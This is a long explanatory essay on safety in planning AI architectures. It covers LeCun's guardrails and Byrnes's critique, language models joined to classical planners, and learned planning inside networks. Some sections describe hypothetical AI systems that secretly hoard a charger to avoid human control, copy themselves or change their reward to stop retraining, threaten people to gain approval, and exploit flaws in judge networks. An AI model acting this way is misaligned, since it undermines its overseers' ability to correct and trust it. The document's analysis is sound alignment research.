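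The term can still lose its influence on behaviour, because the configurator sets its weight. If the configurator halves the weight of the 50-point guardrail in the hospital, the corridor's total falls to 20 + 25 = 45 points and the robot takes it instead of the 60-second detour. LeCun sees part of this danger and proposes to let the configurator change only the weights of the intrinsic terms, because more complex changes could make the agent's basic drives, including the guardrails, hard to control. A designer could go further and fix the weights of the guardrails.

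The meaning of a fixed term can also change if the encoder keeps learning, as with any objective computed from latent states. Byrnes raises this problem in the discussion below his 2023 post on the proposal. To keep a guardrail's meaning constant, engineers would have to freeze the encoder too, or recheck the guardrail after every update.

The faster mode acts without checking the guardrails. Its policy learned from plans that took them into account, but in an unfamiliar situation it may do something the planner would have rejected. MuZero did nearly as well without search on most tasks, so designers may be tempted to run such a system mostly in its faster mode.

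Finally, a fixed cost can be wrong from the start, and then it stays wrong. This is the centre of Byrnes's objection.

### How a low battery could become a reason to resist control

Byrnes begins with hunger, pain and curiosity, which LeCun suggests as possible parts of the intrinsic cost. He relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals share some reasons to stay switched on, gain resources and prevent others from changing their goals. In the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example, a robot that fetches coffee has a reason to resist being switched off even if it has no fear of death, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off.

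A robot's hunger could be a line of code that checks the battery. Suppose a flat battery costs 100 points and the world model predicts a 5% chance that the staff will refuse to recharge it, for an expected cost of 5 points. If secretly keeping a spare charger costs only 2 points of effort, the planner will do that, although nothing in the code refers to secrecy or independence. Byrnes makes the same argument about pain, which people might cause or fail to prevent, and curiosity, which they might not satisfy.

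Removing these three terms would not solve the problem, because useful goals such as designing a better solar cell create similar incentives. Curiosity may also be necessary for the system to learn. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview, describes a form of curiosity in which the system estimates how reliable its predictions are, tries the actions it is unsure about, and corrects its world model. But a guardrail that checks predicted states is least reliable for those actions, because the system can't predict their results.

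Many people are kind and cooperative even though they feel hunger and pain. Byrnes attributes this to their other motives, such as friendship and respect for norms, and argues that an AI system will lack these unless somebody builds them in.

In his 2024 slides, LeCun rejects fears of a robot takeover as "a mistaken projection of human nature on machines" and denies that intelligence goes with a desire to dominate. That may be true, but instrumental convergence does not assume that desire. In the example, the robot seeks independence only because of its battery. A stronger reply is that a guardrail could forbid hiding things from the staff. A penalty of 4 points would raise the hidden charger's cost to 6, making it worse than waiting. But the designer has to foresee this kind of behaviour, and the cost function has to detect it in a predicted state.

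The objection also depends on the planner being able to predict what people will do and think of ways around it. A planner that chooses 25 movements of a robot arm can't do this. So the objection applies to the human-level systems LeCun hopes to build, and the experiments on today's planners don't test it.

### Two networks that both have to be right

A designer could try to balance such incentives with a cost that falls with human joy and rises with human pain. Nobody knows how to write code that detects joy, though code for a battery gauge is easy to write. LeCun's paper mentions such terms only briefly, so Byrnes guesses at how they might work. People would watch video from the robot's camera and score it from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether anyone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot. Engineers would then train a network to predict a weighted average of the scores,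 freeze the network, and add it to the intrinsic cost.

Byrnes illustrates the danger with a scene in which people are strapped to beds and given endless heroin, and keep thanking the machine for it. This scene might score perfectly on all five questions. It is one of a very large number of odd situations in which the network's score could be far from what its designers wanted, and Byrnes does not predict that such a system would bring it about.

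Both this network and the critic must therefore be accurate in situations unlike their training data, while the planner searches for their errors. In another of Byrnes's examples, the system edits films of happy people and finds that certain visual textures raise the score far more than happiness does.

Errors in the critic are easier for engineers to repair than errors in the frozen intrinsic-cost network. If the critic predicts the wrong cost for a plan and the robot carries it out, the memory then holds the actual intrinsic cost, and training can correct the critic. If the intrinsic-cost network is wrong, the memory holds the wrong cost, and more training makes the critic reproduce the error. LeCun's rule against changing the intrinsic cost therefore preserves its mistakes as well as its good features, and only people who notice those mistakes can correct them.

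A correction may come too late even for the critic. In a later post, *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes points to plans that may leave people unable to retrain the system, such as copying itself to other computers or changing its reward.

### Could a modified design work?

Byrnes writes that LeCun's architecture may lead to controllable AI if somebody solves the problem of what to put into the intrinsic cost. He finds it easy to think of improvements on LeCun's suggestions, but he also wants a strong reason to believe that the finished system won't turn against people.

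Readers of the post proposed several changes, including replacing visible joy with a prediction of how properly informed, unmanipulated people would judge the outcome before the system acts. This deals with the heroin example, since few people would approve of that future in advance. Byrnes accepts it as an improvement, but a learned network would still have to make the prediction, and the planner would still search for the network's errors.

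Another reader pointed out that the intrinsic cost reads the world model's latent states instead of raw video, which could make it harder to fool. Byrnes agrees that this might help the network generalize, but it makes the labels harder to supply. If a person feels physically well but is distressed, the right label may depend on whether the latent state represents the physical feeling or the distress, and people can't easily tell which. Another proposal was to train separate networks to translate latent states into text. Like the SmartVault's reporter, those networks may learn to give the answers people expect.

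One commenter also thought that LeCun drew too sharp a line between the fixed and the learned parts. Engineers will replace the intrinsic cost between versions of a system, so it also changes, but slowly and under human control. They could slow changes to the world model in the same way, so that the guardrails and the people who check them can keep up. The commenter suggested that the world model's high-level concepts might have to stay almost the same for five years at a time. This would largely solve the problem of shifting meanings, but the system would be slow to learn anything fundamentally new.

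Byrnes himself makes what may be the best argument for the design, which is that engineers know which part of such a system is the world model and which is the critic, even if each contains a trillion numbers that nobody can read. They can therefore consider interventions that would be impossible in a single network. If researchers learned to interpret the critic well enough, they could directly compare the outcomes it rates as good with what its designers wanted, so the intrinsic cost would not have to be perfect.

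### Punishing lies that nobody notices

Byrnes has since turned this criticism into a research programme. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, published in December 2025, he calls LeCun's treatment of the intrinsic cost "cursory and flawed" but credits him with having a proposal, since most researchers in the area have none. He writes that nobody knows the right reward function, and that textbooks on reinforcement learning devote a few paragraphs to what to reward and hundreds of pages to how to maximize it.

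It is hard, for example, to punish an AI for lying, because a reward function that depends on visible behaviour can punish only the lies that someone detects. An AI that never lies and one that never gets caught lying receive the same rewards in training, and Byrnes expects a capable system to learn to avoid getting caught.

LeCun's architecture may have an advantage here because its intrinsic cost evaluates predicted states. It could therefore penalize a future in which a person believes something false, even if that person never finds out. This requires a world model that represents the false belief and a cost that detects it. Byrnes thinks that human social feelings depend on a similar mechanism, in which the brain's reward system responds to what a person is thinking as well as to what happens. He argues that such reward functions deserve much more study.

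He also describes a form of control in which an AI might rate each plan on whether it produces the desired result and whether humans remain in control throughout. The second rating can't depend on the final state alone, because a plan could take control away from people and return it at the end. LeCun's guardrails could express this condition, since they apply to every predicted state, but someone would first have to teach the system what "in control" means.

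Training the critic to match the intrinsic cost more closely can make matters worse, because the planner can then exploit any mistake in that cost more precisely. For example, if the cost depends on human approval, a planner with an accurate critic may threaten people as an efficient way to get it. A designer could stop training the critic early, while it still reflects the ordinary cases, but then it may be wrong about new situations. Byrnes knows of no good way to avoid both problems.

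Fixed drives can at least coexist with kindness, as they do in people. Byrnes guesses that the corresponding part of the human brain would take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of simplified code, and says nobody knows what those lines are. Even if researchers found them, a machine might need something like a human childhood for them to have the same effect.

### Trial and error

LeCun expects engineers to solve such problems gradually. In his 2024 slides, he writes that alignment will come "through trial and error and testing in sand-boxed systems," which are isolated environments where failures do little harm. Turbojets improved in a similar way. Engineers ran them on test stands, found which parts failed and improved the design over decades. They didn't have to prove the first engine safe before building it. A planner with separate parts suits this approach, as the repair of the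 Wall data showed.

The turbojet comparison is weaker for a system that searches for flaws in its own guardrails, because a turbojet does not look for conditions in which its safety tests were wrong. KataGo is a closer parallel, since its defences were followed by new attacks. Trial and error also works only if people survive the errors and can still correct the system. Byrnes also worries that if researchers learn to build the rest of the architecture before they know what to put in the intrinsic cost, others could use their results to build a dangerous system.

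LeCun also compares designing objectives to making laws, which already guide powerful organizations such as companies. But companies look for loopholes, and legislators amend the laws to close them. Courts can also consider what a law was meant to achieve, whereas a planner minimizes the cost exactly as written. The comparison therefore supports having people revise the guardrails regularly more than making them permanent.

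If safety is to come from testing, the guardrails need to be tested too. The Brown slides present DINO-WM and LeWorldModel as results of this line of research. But the experiments with both systems, like those with JEPA-WM, scored plans only by their distance from a goal, with no guardrail cost. These experiments show how well such planners reach a target, but not whether a guardrail would prevent harm on the way.

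As a simple first test in Wall, researchers could add a cost for entering a marked area, run the chosen plans in the simulator, and count how often the agent enters the area when the model predicted it wouldn't. They could then repeat the test with longer searches, because a planner might exploit the model's errors about the guardrail as it exploited the errors about distance.

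## Language models joined to external planners

LeCun's guardrails and the robot planners' goals apply to latent states, which people can't read directly. Engineers can instead use a language model to connect the parts of a planner through text, formal statements or program code. A user can then state a task in ordinary words, and a person can read much of what passes between the parts. Researchers have built such systems in at least four ways, each with a different role for the language model.

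Consider a robot with one gripper and three boxes. A wooden box stands on a cardboard box, and a metal box stands on the floor. The user asks for a tower of all three and warns that the cardboard box can carry only one other box. The quickest plan is to lift the metal box and put it on the wooden one, but this crushes the cardboard box at the bottom. A safe plan takes four actions. The robot lifts the wooden box, puts it on the metal one, lifts the cardboard box and puts it on top.

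| Job of the language model | What it supplies | What people write | How the robot could still crush the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | the starting facts and the goal | the rules of the domain, the planner | the goal puts the cardboard box at the bottom |
| Predictor and judge | possible actions, their outcomes, most of the scoring | the search | the model predicts that the box will hold |
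| Simulator writer | a program that computes outcomes | the rules in words, the search, the tests | the program lacks the weight limit |
| Proposer | whole plans | the checkers | no checker knows the weight limit |

### Translating a request into a formal goal

Planning researchers have a standard notation for such tasks, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A domain file lists the preconditions and effects of each type of action. For example, the robot can lift a box only if its gripper is empty and nothing stands on the box. A problem file lists the objects, the facts that hold at the start and those that must hold at the end. A classical planner then searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting facts to the required ones. Most of these planners return only plans that are correct for the two files, and will find a plan if one exists and they have enough time.

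Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM+P*, had GPT-4 write only the problem file. An expert wrote the domain file beforehand, and the prompt included one example of a request with its problem file. For the tower, the model should write this goal:

`(and (on cardboard wood) (on wood metal))`

The planner would return the four-action plan, and the language model would translate it into English. The world model in this design is the domain file, so translation is the only learned step.

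The researchers tested the system and GPT-4 alone on 20 tasks in each of seven domains. In Blocksworld, where a robot restacks blocks, the system found an optimal plan for 90% of tasks. GPT-4 alone, with an example plan to follow, did so for 15%. In a cocktail-mixing domain, the system found a working plan for every task and GPT-4 alone found none. But both failed every task about painting floor tiles. Without an example in its prompt, the system solved no tasks in any domain.

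Most failures came from faulty problem files, such as one that left out which floor tiles were connected. The planner then found no plan, so the robot would have stayed where it was. A more dangerous mistake would be this goal for the tower:

`(and (on metal wood) (on wood cardboard))`

It also describes a tower of all three boxes. If the domain file has no weight limit, the planner returns the two-action plan, which satisfies the goal but crushes the cardboard box.

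### Flawless plans for the wrong problem

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for counting such mistakes. It has 145,918 pairs of descriptions and problem files from three domains. A file is parseable if it is valid PDDL, solvable if some plan reaches its goal, and correct if it defines the same problem as the reference file.

Correctness is hard to check because two different files can state the same problem. The benchmark's algorithm turns each file into a graph of objects and facts. It adds every fact that must be true whenever the goal is reached, then tries to match the objects so that the two graphs are identical. This lets a file use other names or leave out obvious facts without counting as wrong.

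In 2024, 94.4% of GPT-4o's files were solvable but only 24.8% were correct. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on about 60 of the benchmark's problems each, with up to two repair attempts.

| Model | Tested in | Parseable | Solvable | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 96.1% | 94.4% | 24.8% |
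| GPT-4.1-mini | 2026 | 100% | 65.0% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 100% | 100% | 93.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2026 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The procedures and sample sizes differ from those in 2024, so an exact comparison is impossible. But repair does not explain the improvement, because GPT-5.5 got 93.2% right and Opus 4.7 got 96.7% on the first attempt. On these three domains, strong models' outputs are now correct nearly as often as they are solvable.

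The original gap also overstated the danger. Zuo and colleagues found that many of the 2024 errors occurred because models declared object types, such as "block", that the domain file did not contain. Accuracy rose considerably when they ignored types. A file with an extra type is wrong, but it does not necessarily give a robot the wrong goal.

Rosa and colleagues' results are less certain for harder problems, which involve durations and quantities and where a plan should minimize something such as time or fuel. Of GPT-5.5's files, 98% passed every automatic check, but only 7% matched the reference. For Opus 4.7, the figures were 93% and 25%. The comparison with the reference was stricter than Planetarium's, and a file that fails it may still describe the task correctly. The share of correct files therefore lies somewhere between each model's two figures, but nobody has measured it.

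These tests also supply the rules of the domain. *PDDLCoder* (2026) points out this limit of Planetarium and introduces a test in which the model must work out the preconditions and effects itself. In the tower task, the weight limit belongs in those rules. If the expert left it out, the user's warning cannot be translated, and a good translator should report this instead of writing a goal. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) describes language models that wrote goals even for requests the domain could not express or achieve. *SokoBench* (2026) reports a related failure, in which GPT-5-mini sometimes wrote valid files that did not represent the actual box-pushing puzzle.

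The readable goal is still an advantage over an end-to-end policy such as CoinRun's agent. A user who learns a little notation can see that the second tower goal puts the cardboard box at the bottom, and can correct it in seconds without retraining anything. But reading the goal won't show the user that a rule is missing from the domain file. Reading also gets harder as problems grow, and many Planetarium problems contain more than 40 facts.

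### Letting the language model predict and judge

Many tasks have no domain file. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) uses the language model itself as the world model. In its method, Reasoning via Planning (RAP), one model suggests actions and describes the state each action would lead to. A hand-written Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) selects which predicted states to explore further.

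In Blocksworld, the score for each step combines the probability that the language model assigns to the action with a hand-written rule based on how many of the goal's conditions hold in the predicted state. With this search, LLaMA-33B solved an average of 64% of problems that needed two, four or six steps. When only prompted to reason step by step, it solved almost none of them.

For mathematics and logic, the language model supplies more of the score. RAP can prompt it to judge whether a step is correct and use the probability of the answer "Yes", or it can sample several answers and measure how often they agree. Agreement is weak protection against systematic errors, because a model that repeats the same mistake also produces matching answers. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey of such methods, lists RAP's evaluator as the same language model that proposes the steps.

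In the tower task, the model might predict that the metal box rests on the wooden one and that the tower is complete. A hand-written scoring function that counts the boxes in the tower would then give the two-action plan the maximum score. An expert can look for the weight limit in LLM+P's domain file, but in this model the corresponding knowledge is spread through the network, and the model may apply it in one prediction and not in the next.

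Predicting the outcome of an action before taking it helps when the action is hard to undo. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents WebDreamer, which does this for agents that use websites, where a wrong click can place an order. GPT-4o suggests several actions, describes how each would change the page, and rates each predicted outcome as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). The program averages several ratings for each action, carries out the action with the highest average, and repeats the process from the real page that results.

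| Method | VisualWebArena (test copies of sites) | Online-Mind2Web (real sites) | Mind2Web-Live (real sites) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing actions without prediction | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% |
| WebDreamer | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| Trying actions out and going back | 26.2% | not feasible | not feasible |

The predictions account for much of the gain. When GPT-4o rated the actions without first predicting their results, it did only slightly better than the agent without any planning. WebDreamer also took about a quarter as long as the method that tried actions out.

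WebDreamer gained less when it looked two or three steps ahead. After the first predicted page, GPT-4o tended to suggest a helpful next action even if the page had no button for it. Every path then seemed to lead toward the goal, and the ratings could no longer separate good first actions from bad ones. This differs from model exploitation, because WebDreamer compared only a few actions at a time and so had little opportunity to exploit errors in the ratings.

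### More search against a learned judge

A program that compares thousands of options puts much more pressure on its judge. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect for reward models, networks that learn to predict which answers people prefer. They used one large reward model as a stand-in for real human preferences and trained smaller ones on its judgments. Then they sampled *n* answers from a language model, kept the one that a small reward model rated highest, and scored it with the large one. The gain in the true score followed a simple curve:

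$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}}$$

Here *d* measures how far the selection has moved from the language model's ordinary answers, and α and β depend on the reward model. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, choosing the best of 10 answers gains 0.83, and choosing the best of 150 gains the maximum, 1.00. Choosing the best of 10,000 gains only 0.81, although the small reward model rates that answer highest.

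Charlie Snell and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2024 for mathematics problems, where a learned judge rated each step of a solution. With a budget of only a few solutions, searching step by step beat choosing among complete solutions. It often did worse when the budget was large, and on the easiest problems more search lowered accuracy. Some of the highest-rated solutions ended in useless, repetitive steps, and others were only a step or two long.

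In 2025 Audrey Huang and colleagues proved that choosing the answer a reward model scores highest out of *n* can give worse results as *n* grows if the reward model is imperfect. They also designed a more cautious selection rule whose guarantee does not weaken with more samples. The robot planner's performance on the Wall task likewise rose and then fell as its search continued.

These results weaken the case for planning with a language model as judge. An explicit search with a learned judge optimizes a network's estimate of whether an outcome fits the request, rather than a written objective, even if the request in the prompt is perfectly clear. The longer the search runs, the more likely it is to find outcomes for which that estimate is wrong. Engineers can limit the search or recheck the chosen outcome with a different judge, but both remedies need some measure of true success to show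 when the search has gone too far.

### Simulators written as code

A language model can also write the world model once, as a program, and take no part in the planning. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game in words and records of five games. The model wrote a Python program that lists the legal moves, computes the result of each move and decides when the game is over. MCTS then chose moves by running this program 1,000 times per turn.

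For the tower, such a program would contain a function that takes the positions of the boxes and an action and returns the new positions. A person could search the program for the line about the cardboard box. A computer could run it on recorded actions and compare its results with the recorded ones. The researchers corrected their programs this way, using every recorded move as a test. When a program failed a test, Gemini received the error message and wrote a new version, until all tests passed or it had made 500 attempts.

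This approach produced correct programs for all five games without hidden information, including two that the researchers had invented or adapted. Games with hidden cards or pieces were harder because the program must also guess what the player can't see. The researchers checked these programs on 10,000 new moves.

| Game | Correct results of moves | Correct guesses about hidden facts | Calls to Gemini |
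|---|---|---|---|
| Quadranto (new) | 100% | 98.6% | 6 |
| Leduc poker | 99.8% | 100% | 4.4 |
| Bargaining | 98.3% | 100% | 23 |
| Hand of war (new) | 98.1% | 93.6% | 144 |
| Gin rummy | 74.6% | 53.8% | 500 |

The researchers suspect that gin rummy's long scoring procedure caused the trouble. But the program had also failed its original tests, so users would have known before playing that it was faulty.

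In all five games without hidden information, the planner beat Gemini 2.5 Pro when Gemini chose its own moves, and it played about as well as a planner with the true rules. It also beat or matched Gemini in four of the five games with hidden information, though the gin rummy result reflects Gemini's poor play more than the quality of the simulator.

### A missing rule that passes every test

A program can pass all its tests and still be wrong in the situations that matter. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) uses a small chess-like game with an extra rule that the player with more pieces wins if neither side has captured the opposing general after 100 moves. The rule decides only 2.5% of games between random players but about half of the games between competent planners.

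Aguilar Martín measured the rule's effect by having a planner without it play 2,400 games against one that had it. Each planner ran 600 simulations per move. The planner without the rule scored 40.4%, counting draws as half a win, while a planner with the correct rules scored 49.5% against the same opponent. The incomplete simulator was right about more than 98% of the positions its planner examined, but its errors concerned the positions that decided the game.

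A GPT-5.4 model then wrote 20 simulators from a description that omitted the rule. Nine passed the test on random games, and the rule never decided a game in any of their test samples. Those nine simulators scored 34.5%. With a complete description, all 20 simulators passed and scored 47.1%.

The chance of missing such a rule depends on how rare it is in the test games. If a rule comes into play in a share *r* of random games, *N* independent games will all miss it with probability

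$$(1-r)^N$$

With *r* = 0.025 and 40 test games, this is about 36%. With 200 games it falls below 1%, so more testing is enough for a rule of this kind. But a rule that matters in one random game out of 10,000 needs about 30,000 test games for a 95% chance of appearing at least once. The same problem arises in the tower example, because a robot that moves boxes at random seldom builds a full tower on the cardboard box, but a planner that has to build a tower may build one there at once.

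The language model correctly encoded the rules in the description but did not infer the omitted one from recorded games. Showing it more examples didn't help, even when Aguilar Martín chose them to reveal the rule. Adding the rule to the description worked much better. The original mistake was therefore a person's omission, which neither the language model nor the tests exposed.

Testing the program where the planner will use it is a better safeguard than testing it on random games. In a game built to show the problem, a faulty function for guessing hidden facts passed all 8,156 checks, but the planner using it then lost every game. Replacing one of 2,000 random test games with one played by a trusted planner exposed the fault. For very small worlds, a computer can check every case. Aguilar Martín compared a tic-tac-toe simulator with the true rules in all 5,478 reachable positions and found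 no error that could affect the planner.

Both studies of code simulators had the true rules available for comparison. A household robot would have only recordings, and if nobody ever stacked two boxes on a third, the recordings can't show that the third would have collapsed. Code also suits games better than kitchens because a game's state fits into a short list of symbols. Within those limits, code is the easiest of these learned world models to repair. Once someone notices the missing weight limit, adding one line corrects the error for every future plan, while correcting a neural network's predictions takes new training data and may change other predictions.

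### Proposals and outside checkers

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, let the language model propose complete plans but not approve them. Separate programs, called critics, check each plan. If they find problems, they report them and the model tries again. In the tower task, the model may first propose the two-action plan. A critic that checks the weight limit rejects it and reports which box would be crushed, and the model can then propose the four-action plan.

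If the critics are sound, every plan that passes is correct under their model of the world, even if the language model is poor. The language model acts as a policy prior with full control over which plans the system considers, because the critics only check the plans it proposes. A poor language model therefore makes the system slow or unsuccessful.

Errors enter through the critics' rules. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that language models can help write these rules if people check and refine them. A critic may then omit the weight limit for the same reasons that a domain file or a simulator might.

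Replacing the sound critics with a language model removes the guarantee. Kambhampati and colleagues report that when GPT-4 criticized its own solutions to map-colouring puzzles, its results got worse because it failed to recognise correct solutions and replaced them. More recently, Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of one language model's verdicts on PDDL files. The model had accepted 12 files, 3 of which misstated the task, and rejected 12, 8 of which were faithful to it.

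A critic's small error rate does more harm when good plans are rare, as with guardrails that rely on a fallible world model. If a critic accepts every good plan and 1% of the bad ones, about 8% of the accepted plans are bad when one proposal in ten is good, and about 91% are bad when one in a thousand is good.

### How much planning happens inside the model in late 2026

Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models can't plan by themselves, and reported that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked on average. That figure is out of date. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) compares newer models with and without a classical planner on PlanBench, a standard set of planning problems. Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% either way. With the planner, GPT-5.4 solved every problem in three of the four groups and more than 90% in the other, but it did much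 worse alone. The planner also raised GPT-5-mini's average from 76.6% to 91.6%. Expectations have moved far enough that another 2025 paper is titled *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*.

Agents that act as they go remain less reliable. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) gave language models tasks described in ordinary language and checked every action against a PDDL model hidden from the agents. The best combination of model and method solved 78% of the solvable tasks offline but only 40% online, where agents mostly acted without inspecting the state. Results depended more on the language model than on the prompting strategy or the surrounding architecture, so developers may improve plans more by using a better model than by building a more elaborate planning loop.

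Little is public about how the leading commercial agents work internally, so outsiders cannot say exactly how often they call a separate planner. In the common design, a language model reads the latest result, chooses its next action and repeats. It has no explicitly programmed search over predicted outcomes, and its objective is a request in words that the network interprets. Such an agent can still call a classical planner as a tool, or write one. When a coding agent runs tests on its own program, the tests also provide an external check, though on the finished code rather than the plan behind it.

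The debate about explicit planners therefore applies directly to a fairly narrow group of systems, such as robots, game programs and schedulers built around a separate search. For general-purpose agents, it applies mainly to the tools and checks around the language model. As models get better at planning alone, an outside planner improves their performance less, and on PlanBench it already gives Gemini 3 Flash no benefit. Developers who still want a goal file that a user can read, or a plan that a program can check, will have to choose them for safety and accept the extra work of writing the domain rules, keeping them up to date, and noticing when a request needs something the rules leave out.

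## Whether the learned parts plan for themselves

Some language models can plan without an outside planner, so the networks inside an explicit planner might learn to plan too. The case for explicit planners assumes that the only search in the system is the one people wrote, and that it serves the objective people wrote. If training gave a world model or a policy prior its own search and its own objective, a person reading the code would not see either one.

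### How training could produce a second planner

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) argues that learned parts can plan for themselves. In the paper's terms, an optimizer is a system that searches through options for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because it doesn't search for anything. Training is an optimizer because it searches for network weights that give good results. If the resulting network also runs a search of this kind, it is a mesa-optimizer.

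That network's objective may differ from the training objective, because training selects networks by their results. The CoinRun agent learned a wrong goal this way, and a mesa-optimizer with a wrong goal could also plan how to achieve it.

Hubinger and colleagues expect search to be most useful when situations vary a great deal. In their simple model, training has a total budget of *P* to spend on *N* kinds of situation that each need different behaviour. It can tune the network for each kind separately, or spend *f*(*x*) on giving the network an ability *x* to search when it acts. The total effort that benefits each situation is then

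$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

Suppose *P* is 1,000 and each unit of search ability uses 20 of it. With 10 kinds of situation, tuning alone gives each kind 100 units, while putting all of *P* into search gives each kind 50. With 100 kinds, tuning gives each kind only 10 units, and search still gives 50. Training may also favour search because it is compact. A general method for solving mazes takes less space to store than a list of every turn in one long maze.

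### Which parts would benefit from a search

Hard-coding the search should make the learned parts less likely to plan for themselves. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that hard-coded tree search leaves less for a learned search to add, and that training a network to predict reward selects for accurate predictions instead of useful behaviour. They don't consider this a guarantee, because the predicted reward can still be wrong in new situations.

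How much the pressure on a learned part to plan for itself falls probably depends on the part. Search would do little to help a world model predict how a block moves when pushed. But if the scene contains people, the model can predict them better by working out which actions would serve their goals. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a network able to reason about people's planning could reuse the same machinery to plan for itself.

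A value head has to sum up the rest of a game in one number, which is easier if the network looks ahead. Training encourages lookahead even more directly in a policy prior, because in programs such as KataGo the prior learns from the written search, and its training error falls as it reproduces more of that search. The written search therefore makes a second search inside the network less necessary, but it also trains the prior to imitate search.

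A world model can run a search without having a goal of its own. To predict a chess player's next move, a model may search for the move that best helps that player win. The prediction doesn't favour either side, and the player's opponent can use it too. A world model with its own goal would make predictions that lead the planner toward some outcome, even when those predictions are false.

If a robot's world model underestimates the risk of slipping because its data contained few wet floors, that is an ordinary error. It would be more suspicious if the model underestimated the risk on every route past a certain door and overestimated it on all other routes, whatever the robot's task. Even that pattern needs careful interpretation, because the expert's habits in the demonstrations were enough to make the AnyGoal models' predictions look as though they served a goal.

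### Look-ahead in a chess program's policy prior

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a chess program that combines a hand-written tree search with a learned policy prior and value head. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tests whether Leela's policy network looks ahead when the tree search is switched off. On its own, this network is rated above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

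The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker network did not. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight, Black captures it, and White gives checkmate with a rook. If Leela's network looks ahead, it should represent the rook's move before choosing the knight's.

Leela's network keeps a separate list of numbers for each square of the board. The researchers changed the position slightly, for instance by adding a piece, and copied one square's numbers from the network's run on the changed position into its run on the original. Copying the numbers for the square where the third move would land typically reduced the odds of the correct first move enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. Copying those for the most influential unrelated square would lower 50% only to about 37%.

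They also found that one of the roughly 1.5 million numbers controlling how information moves between squares links the third move's square to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting that number to zero had an effect large enough to lower a 50% probability to 18% or less. Finally, a probe they trained on the network's internal activity correctly predicted where the third move would land 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

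Jenner and colleagues chose these puzzles because they probably require look-ahead, so the results don't show how often the network uses it in ordinary positions. They also followed only one line of play, and a search has to compare several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network considers several lines and can process information up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly between positions.

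The network's look-ahead doesn't always decide its move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose after each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer chose the winning move but the final output replaced it, usually with a quieter one. The tests for look-ahead gave similar results on these puzzles and on solved ones. But the late layers increasingly favored safe chess moves, such as protecting the king. When the researchers adjusted the network's activity to weaken one such tendency, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

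Leela's training method does not favor this caution on these puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces its training targets on them, the winning move received 93.1% of the visits on average. Such positions probably never occurred in training, so the network seems to have applied a tendency that works in most games. The full program still found the winning moves if it searched long enough, but the final layer increased the amount of search it needed.

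So this policy prior does look ahead, and in some positions it has a preference that conflicts with the program's objective. The look-ahead supports the winning move, but the preference overrides it. There is no evidence that the look-ahead serves the preference.

### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

The best evidence of learned planning comes from an agent with no hand-coded search or separate world model. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained the agent on 250 million moves of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless move, such as pushing one into a corner, can make a level unsolvable.

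The researchers trained probes to read two predictions from the agent's internal activity at each square: the direction from which the agent will next enter the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Drawn as arrows on the board, these predictions form a plan. The plan grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and changed when a route turned out to be blocked. The plan became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving.

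To test whether this plan controls the agent, the researchers built levels with a short and a long route. They then altered the agent's internal activity to remove the short route from the plan and add the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also made random changes of similar size.

| Layer changed | Agent's route | Agent's route, random change | Box's route | Box's route, random change |
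|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that a similar network's plan predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. The network also sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute.

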